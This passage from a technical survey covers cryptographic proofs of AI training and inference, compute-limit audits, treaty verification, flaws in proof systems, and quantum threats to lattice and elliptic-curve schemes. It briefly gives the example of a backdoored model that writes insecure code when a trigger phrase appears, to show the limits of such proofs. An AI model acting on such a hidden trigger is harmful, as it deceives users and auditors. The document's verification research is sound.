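Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and computes wx. For the input x = 2, the correct output is 10, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the correct one. The forward pass gives 6, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 1/16, the update subtracts −1 from the weight, making it 4. The model now outputs 8, which is closer to 10. A proof of this step would show that the output was 6, the gradient was −16 and the new weight is 4.

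In a transformer, the backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, so sumcheck can prove it. If a layer computes Y = XW, and G is the matrix of gradients for Y, then

gradient for W = XᵀG, and gradient for X = GWᵀ.

The gradient for X passes to the previous layer, where the same calculation repeats. Each large product in the forward pass therefore requires two more in the backward pass. Lookups handle the slopes of softmax and the activation function just as they handle the functions themselves.

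*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to large language models. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update while hiding the weights and the training data. It covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains only small adapter matrices, similar to those SPRINT uses. Freezing W removes the need for XᵀG, one of the three large products.

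According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, on an A100 with 80 GB of memory. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Committing to the base model takes another 156 to 554 seconds, but this is done only once. For the largest model, proving 1,000 steps would take one chip almost three days. More chips could shorten this time, since the prover can save the weights from every step and prove many steps at once.

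### One certificate for many steps

The proofs of individual training steps must form a chain. After each step, the prover commits to the new weights, and the next proof must start from that commitment. A commitment to the dataset, together with a fixed rule for choosing examples, prevents the prover from skipping data or picking convenient examples.

Checking a long chain of proofs is slow if the verifier has to check the proof for every training step. In Xia and colleagues' measurements of VeriLoRA, verification took 14–31% as long as proving. At those rates, checking 1,000 steps of a 13-billion-parameter model would take 10 to 21 hours.

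Folding reduces this work by merging two claims of the same form into one. Suppose a prover claims that 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. It first commits to the cross term, 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and both sides combine the claims:

(2 + 10·4) × (3 + 10·5) = 6 + 10·22 + 100·20.

Both sides equal 2,226. If the prover had claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, the combined equation would hold for at most two values of the random number, whatever cross term it had committed to. The prover can fold in the next claim in the same way, and after a thousand steps only one claim is left to prove. Real systems fold whole lists of equations at once, using commitments to the numbers instead of the numbers themselves.

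VFT, another system for LoRA fine-tuning, folds its proofs of single steps into one certificate for the whole run. Xia and colleagues list proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, on two to four chips with 80 GB of memory each, and a verification time of less than 200 milliseconds. They found no model size reported for these figures, so VFT's apparent lead over VeriLoRA could come partly from a smaller model or extra chips.

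### Proofs that training protected privacy

Sometimes an auditor needs to know only that the training had a particular property. For a model trained on patient records, a regulator might want evidence that nobody can extract any patient's data. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the weights. The trainer first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The trainer then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

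A trainer has a reason to skip clipping gradients and adding noise, because both usually make the model less accurate. The proof must show that the trainer clipped every gradient and added the declared noise. It must also show that the noise was random, since a trainer free to choose the noise could choose zero. One solution is to derive the noise from two secret numbers, one from the trainer and one from the auditor.

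Confidential-DPproof, a 2024 system, took about 100 hours to certify the training of a model with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. VeriDP is much faster. Xia and colleagues list times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on a single CPU core, for networks of up to 11.2 million parameters. But at 8.5 seconds per example, a single pass through 50,000 examples would take almost five days, and training usually requires many passes.

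### Certifying the finished model

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid proving the training steps altogether. Their protocol certifies how well the finished model performs on texts that the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which results are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor reveals the texts.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result.

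The usual measure is the model's loss in predicting each next token. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is the sum of their negative logarithms, 2.30, or 0.77 per token. A lower loss means better predictions. Results that Liang and colleagues cite suggest the differences are large enough to be useful. In one study, further training on biomedical texts lowered the loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99.

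The auditor can choose other measures without changing most of the proof. It can compare the model's losses on texts about two groups of people to check for unequal treatment. An unusually low loss on one person's medical record may mean the model has memorized it. The auditor can also test whether the model assigns a high probability to refusing dangerous requests.

The time for such a proof does not depend on the length of the training run. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. Committing to the weights, which is done once for each model, takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters.

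zkLLMPoT can verify that a model does what its developer claims, but not that the developer used the data it declared. Although its name ends in "proof of training", it doesn't prove that any particular training took place. A developer that had copied a competitor's weights would pass the same audit.

The table compares these systems with Kaizen and ZKAudit, two earlier ones that also prove training steps.

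| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s |
| ZKAudit | One full training step | 3.5 million | 328 s |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion, mostly frozen | 249 s |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step, folded into a certificate | Not reported | 17–31 s |
| VeriDP | Clipping and noise for one example | 11.2 million | Up to 8.5 s |
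| zkLLMPoT | Loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s, from separate benchmarks |

### The distance to pretraining

None of these systems comes close to proving the pretraining of a frontier model, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations on 16,384 H100 chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites estimates that a run of this kind costs $60 million to $120 million.

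If proofs took a thousand times as much computing as the training, as with VeriLoRA, proving a training run that cost $60 million to $120 million would cost $60 billion to $120 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proofs for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Even at FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, which applies only to running a finished model, they would cost about $7 billion.

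Proving pretraining is technically difficult as well as expensive. VeriLoRA updates only small adapters, while pretraining updates every weight. Pretraining also splits each step across thousands of chips, and no existing prover accounts for the traffic between them.

### Checking training by sampling

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check whether large training runs follow rules without requiring a proof of every step. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to show how those weights were produced. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

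Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask the developer to explain the weights recorded on them, and rerun parts of the training to check the explanation. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips and left a record on each, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run.

Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for long runs on models with billions of parameters. But rerunning the training requires access to the weights and data, so the two sides need a computer that both of them trust. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid this by combining sampling with proofs. Their blueprint, from June 2026, works as follows:

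1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a secret description of the training procedure.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran the first training step on them correctly.
3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the hashes.
4. A device that the auditor installs on the network records hashes of the data passing between machines.
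5. The auditor picks a step and some random values within it. The developer reruns that part of the step and proves that the values match the published hashes, the network records and the declared procedure.

With commitments alone, the developer could train one model and publish hashes from an invented run. The auditor's network device addresses this weakness because the invented values would also have to match the traffic it observed.

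The proof covers the floating-point operations that the chips performed, including their rounding. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, so proving all of them would be far too slow, and the proof checks a random sample instead. If 1% of the values in a matrix product are wrong, checking 4,605 random ones misses the error about once in 10^20 attempts.

This figure applies to a step the auditor has already picked. Catching violations in a small part of a run takes many more checks. If a developer used forbidden data in 1,000 of a million steps, an audit of 100 random steps would catch it only about 10% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% would require checking about 3,000 steps.

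### Limits on computing power

The same records can support a claim about the total amount of computing. The developer declares a limit before the run, and each step adds its number of operations to a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared limit.

If each step takes 3 × 10^19 operations and the limit is 10^25, the run reaches the limit after about 333,000 steps, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for any later step. The auditor learns that the run stayed below the limit but doesn't learn the model's architecture. The developer could also prove that the run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public filter flagged less than a certain share of the data.

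Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the blueprint would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same results when the developer reruns a step. The estimate excludes the proofs themselves, which the researchers expect to cost less than 1% of the training budget. This overhead is far below Baker's factor of 500,000, largely because the blueprint proves a sample of the computation instead of all of it.

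Nobody has built the complete system, so these numbers are goals more than results. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6–8.2%. For the backward pass of attention alone, the slowdown was 23–82% and grew with the length of the text. One common way of splitting a model across chips would lose 64–89% of its communication speed with the settings now available. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs in several data centers, all important for current frontier models.

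Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months. They consider proving the backward pass the riskiest part, and write that nobody has demonstrated this for a million parameters or more. Kaizen and VeriLoRA have both done so above that size using whole-number arithmetic, so the claim can be right only for the floating-point operations that the blueprint needs.

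### Agreements between states

Such tools are needed mainly because a competitor's promise to follow shared rules means little if the competitor can secretly break it. Lawfare argues that industry-wide safety rules require strong evidence of compliance to keep competition fair. Competing states have even more reason to suspect each other. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that under older treaties, international inspectors check nuclear material and declared chemical plants, while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. They argue that the tools must exist before negotiations begin.

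Several proposals give cryptography a part in such a system. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography, alongside hardware checks and whistleblower protection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, considers how states could inspect each other's hardware and code and how certain a verifier needs to be. It also argues that strict rules for even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful, so an agreement doesn't have to wait until states can verify everything.

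*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives sample rules for an agreement that could include the United States and China. One rule would require developers to commit to every saved version of a model, and to the training data used between versions, by filing hashes with at least one independent body. Hashing takes far less computing than producing a proof and, if done properly, reveals nothing about the model or data. The developer could not change the record afterwards, and the body could ask for proofs if a dispute arose.

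Anthropic suggested when it released FlashProve that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. FlashProve does not cover training, so it could not directly check a limit on training. It could show that a company's public service still runs a model the company registered before a pause began. It could also confirm how much of a data center's declared work was spent running that model, but it could not show that the remaining chips were idle.

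### Arguments for and against cryptographic verification

The strongest argument for proofs is that rivals do not have to trust each other's equipment. A few companies make the chips for trusted hardware, and a state may doubt that a foreign manufacturer would refuse to help its own government forge a signature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that such hardware usually offers limited protection against physical tampering, which a state that owns the data center could readily attempt. Other countries can check a proof without trusting the hardware or seeing the developer's weights.

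Critics can rightly object that complete proofs of pretraining still require too much computation. The objection is much weaker for test scores, as the estimates for Sable and FlashProve suggest, and sampling could make some checks of training practical. Progress has also been fast. At the workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said that the gap between proving and running a model had been closing over the past two years.

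A more basic objection is that a proof about one data center cannot rule out a secret training run in an undeclared one, and cryptography alone cannot solve this problem. Supporters reply that large runs need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track by other means. At declared sites, sensors could measure power use to show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. Baker described another approach at the workshop, in which a data center has to answer questions about the contents of its memory or prove that it has erased them. A chip whose memory is full of data chosen by the inspector has no room for a hidden model. These methods can reduce the problem, but they again require inspectors, sensors and intelligence work.

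The training blueprint has a similar weakness. Its most secure version relies on a device that the auditor owns and installs in the developer's data center. The developer must trust that the device will not leak secrets, and the auditor must trust that nobody has tampered with it. Proofs therefore reduce the need for trust between rivals, but the best available plan for training does not remove it.

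The tools are also immature. A treaty could break down over a bug that makes the verifier accept a false proof or reject a valid one. Open-source code reduces this risk because each side can inspect the verifier and write its own. Machine-checked proofs of the protocol, like FlashProve's, reduce it further. Still, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the methods discussed there, including those outside cryptography, are not ready for use at scale.

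### Current rules and deployments

No law in force appears to require a cryptographic proof about an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above a threshold of 10^25 operations carry systemic risk, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the Act relies on developers to report how much computing they used. A 2023 American executive order worked similarly, with a threshold of 10^26, until it was revoked in 2025. The United Nations document likewise describes rules in the European Union, the United States and China as based on oversight bodies and self-reporting, and argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

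The closest voluntary commitment is Anthropic's public promise to develop a prototype of provable inference, which FlashProve appears to fulfill. The promise does not oblige the company to supply proofs to customers or auditors, and FlashProve's published tests used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not Anthropic's Claude models.

Commercial use is just beginning. Attestable, the company that reported proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, launched on August 11, 2026 with $20 million in funding. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a system that handles up to 16,000 tokens, uses whole-number arithmetic for matrix products, and has only early test results, which the company labels "alpha". Developers can also download ezkl and FlashProve to produce proofs themselves. But no regulator, outside auditor or government is known to have relied on a zero-knowledge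 proof to assess a large language model.

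## What a valid proof does not establish

A regulator relying on such proofs would first have to check what each one states. Xia and colleagues point out that a valid proof certifies only the relation its designer encoded, and that it covers a customer's request only if that relation ties the model, the input and the computation together. In the audit protocol of Liang and colleagues, for example, the public part of the statement consists of the declared architecture, the quantity to measure, the test texts, a commitment to the weights and the claimed result, and the proof covers nothing else about the model.

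If a model replies that 7 × 8 = 54, a proof can show that the committed weights produced this reply, but the arithmetic is still wrong. If someone trained a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, the provider could attach a valid proof to every piece of insecure code. Finding such faults requires testing the model itself.

An auditor's test results apply to a customer's reply only if both refer to the same commitment, so the customer's software has to compare the two commitments. A model with the same weights may refuse a request under one system prompt and comply under another, so a commitment to the weights alone does not fully identify the system that the auditor tested. FlashProve-Next commits to more than the weights. If the provider changes a hidden prompt, for example, the public identifier also changes, and customers can see that the old test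 results may no longer apply.

Even this broad statement does not cover every part of a modern service. If a model uses a search tool, the proof does not show that the search results were true. Song also excludes text that a second model writes, such as a summary of hidden reasoning, unless the provider commits to that model as well. The statement also still holds if the model cuts its own reasoning short under the committed prompt.

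A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the only one running. The provider can use other models for requests that come without a proof. In Song's scheme, the proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the rules, but not which chip produced it. Song argues that this freedom saves the provider no computing, because producing the record later takes at least as much as honest inference. But it matters to a treaty inspector who wants to know what particular chips were doing. A proof of correct inference also doesn't always mean that a large model did real work, as Song acknowledges for some ways of cheating FlashProve-Next.

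### Errors in the proof system

Even if the statement is the right one, the software may fail to check it. In the matrix example, the chain of sumchecks ended with the claim B(4, 5) = 18, and the verifier had to check that value against the published commitment. The released zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues modified omits this check, so its proofs can pass with altered weights. The customer would then have no evidence about which model ran. This flaw was in the code and does not mean the published protocol is wrong.

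Several later papers compared their systems with zkLLM, but speed tests are unlikely to expose a missing check, because honest proofs pass with or without it. To find the flaw, someone has to construct false proofs and see whether the verifier rejects them.

The theory behind a proof system can also have gaps. Research in 2025 showed that some proof systems using the Fiat–Shamir method, which takes the challenges from a hash function, can accept false statements about specially built computations.

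Machine-checked proofs in Lean can rule out mistakes in the mathematical argument. In FlashProve, they cover the protocol but not the C++ and graphics-chip programs, which rely on tests, as Solberg notes. FlashProve-Next has 28 Lean modules with 696 definitions and theorems. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Song reports that none of these placeholders remain. The theorems cover the soundness of each round of the protocol, the method for sampling tokens, the rule that a token attends only to earlier ones, and six of the small circuits that the prover uses. Several important parts remain outside Lean:

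| Part without a machine-checked proof | What an error could cause |
|---|---|
| The link between the circuit code and the formal model | The program checks different equations from those in the theorems |
| The argument that data passing the random checks is close to a valid encoding | A prover commits to false data |
| The full zero-knowledge argument | Proofs reveal something about the weights or hidden prompts |
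| The bounds on rounding errors | The verifier accepts errors too large for rounding to explain, or an honest provider fails |

Song tried 14 kinds of cheating against the later version, and it caught all of them. Such tests are more informative than honest runs, but they cover only the attacks that someone thought of.

A theorem's guarantee also depends on its definitions. FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider cut short, which doesn't violate its soundness theorem because the statement does not require a complete reply. Lean can check the reasoning, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem guarantees what customers need.

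### Leaks that the cryptography allows

Zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation (MPC) both reveal the agreed output, and enough outputs can expose the secrets used to compute them. Suppose a secret model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A customer who enters (1, 0) and then (0, 1) gets back w₁ and then w₂. A proof with each answer would only confirm that these values were correct.

Language models are much harder to reconstruct, but their full lists of scores also reveal information about their weights. A model might compute its scores for 32,000 tokens by multiplying 4,096 activations by a weight matrix. Every list of scores is then a weighted sum of the matrix's 4,096 columns. Someone who collects somewhat more than 4,096 lists from different prompts can work out the model's width and learn a good deal about the matrix. The parties in an MPC protocol therefore have a reason to reveal only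 the chosen token, even though finding it in secret requires more communication.

Outputs can also reveal information about inputs. If a hospital proves to an insurer that an approved model predicted diabetes, the insurer learns something important about the patient without seeing the medical record.

Timing and proof size can also leak information. A longer text usually takes longer to prove, so a customer could use the delay to estimate the length of a hidden system prompt. Song therefore requires that a proof's size, arrival time, place in the queue and chance of failure not depend on secrets. One solution is to pad every request to a public maximum, but padding a 300-token request to 1,024 tokens makes the prover cover about 3.4 times as many positions. In MPC, the servers repeat the protocol for every new token, so they can count the tokens in a reply unless they always run a fixed number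 of steps.

FlashProve-Next reveals whatever the ordinary service already shows, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens and how much of the prompt came from a cache. It also publishes upper limits on sizes. Song wants to hide the model's depth, width and number formats, but the current version still reveals the rough dimensions of some models. In Liang and colleagues' audit, the architecture is public. A competitor could use it to estimate the model's parameter count and running cost, but not its weights.

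Limits on queries can make exact copying impractical. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights contains up to 1.1 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so if the weights can't be compressed, copying them exactly from the replies would take at least 75 billion tokens. A rough imitation needs far fewer. Query limits protect individuals much less, because whether a particular patient's record was in the training data is a single bit. A customer can also get around the limits by opening several accounts.

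Adding noise to the output can hide small differences. In the earlier example of 1,000 secret test questions, replacing one question could change the score by one point and reveal how the model had answered. If the parties add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, this difference is lost in the noise of a single test, and the published score is typically off by about one percentage point. But if each test has fresh noise, the average of N tests has a standard deviation of

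10/√N,

which is 1 point after 100 tests and 0.1 after 10,000. Noise therefore works only together with a limit on repeated tests. As with differentially private training, the proof must also show that neither side chose the noise.

### Elliptic curves and hash functions

These guarantees also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Researchers have started to use AI models to test such assumptions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

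Hash-based proofs should withstand a large quantum computer better than those that use KZG or Hyrax, but they still need a large enough safety margin. Sable's soundness error is 2^−103, so a cheater on an ordinary computer would need around 2^103 attempts. Grover's algorithm, a general quantum search method, would need roughly the square root of that, or about 3 × 10^15 steps in sequence, which would take about 100 years at a million steps per second. Having the verifier check more positions increases the margin but makes the proofs longer.

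Elliptic-curve cryptography may fail before anyone builds a large quantum computer. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, after AI companies disclosed weaknesses in systems now in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. One clue is that the NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for includes pairing-based cryptography. KZG commitments need pairings, and according to Solberg, zkLLM and zkGPT use fields that belong to pairing curves of about 256 bits.

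In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less confident because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger curves. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The evidence against 256-bit curves is therefore indirect, but it gives designers of new proof systems another reason to prefer hash-based commitments.

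Anyone who broke these curves could forge new proofs, but could not necessarily read the weights behind old ones. Hyrax can add a random multiple of an extra curve point to each commitment, which makes the commitment equally consistent with every possible set of weights, so breaking the curve later would not reveal which set the prover used.

Secret shares are more exposed while they travel over a network. A share reveals nothing on its own, however powerful the attacker's computer. But if a hospital sends one share to each of two servers over connections that rely on elliptic curves, someone could record both transmissions, decrypt them years later and add the shares to recover the data. Valsorda quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The hospital can reduce the risk by using post-quantum key exchange for its connections now.

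### Lattices and homomorphic encryption

Most homomorphic encryption in private inference relies on lattice problems. In a common one, learning with errors (LWE), the task is to find secret numbers that satisfy many equations only approximately, such as 3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 12 modulo 97. Without the small errors, anyone could solve the equations by ordinary algebra. Efficient schemes use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the coefficients follow a regular pattern. This pattern lets one encrypted message carry thousands of numbers. Each structured block has size n, called the degree, and the number of blocks determines the rank k.

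On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. For a fixed rank, its running time grows like n^O(log n), much more slowly than experts had believed possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose members include Justin Thaler and Yael Kalai, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that running this attack on even the smallest versions of the two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best attacks already known need vastly less computation. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, or on unstructured lattices using quantum computers. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

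Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told*, before seeing the paper, that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but he stressed that current encryption was in no imminent danger. He noted in a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank. The effect on encryption could therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce this growth.

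CIRG's assessment does not discuss homomorphic encryption, but its analysis gives some reason for concern. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree n at 256 and increase the rank for more security, whereas homomorphic encryption typically uses a rank of one and a large n. EncFormer's encrypted messages, for example, each hold 32,768 numbers and need a degree at least that large. Between n = 256 and n = 32,768, the exponent in an exponential attack's running time grows by a factor of 128. If the running time is instead n^O(log n), the exponent grows by a factor of only about 3.5, because it depends on the square of log n. A large degree therefore adds much less protection against such an attack than designers had assumed.

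This comparison does not show how difficult an actual attack would be. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. Homomorphic encryption differs from the US standards in all three, so CIRG's estimate does not apply to it. No one appears to have published a separate estimate for homomorphic encryption.

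The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, so it does not threaten private inference today. But CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and someone could copy encrypted patient records now and decrypt them later. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them. This is practical for exchanging keys, but much harder when a server computes on the encrypted data, because every scheme must support the computation. Switching to unstructured lattices would require larger keys and lose much of the efficiency of packing thousands of numbers into one message. A hospital whose records must stay secret for decades could instead split them among servers that compute only on shares, if it can trust those servers not to collude.
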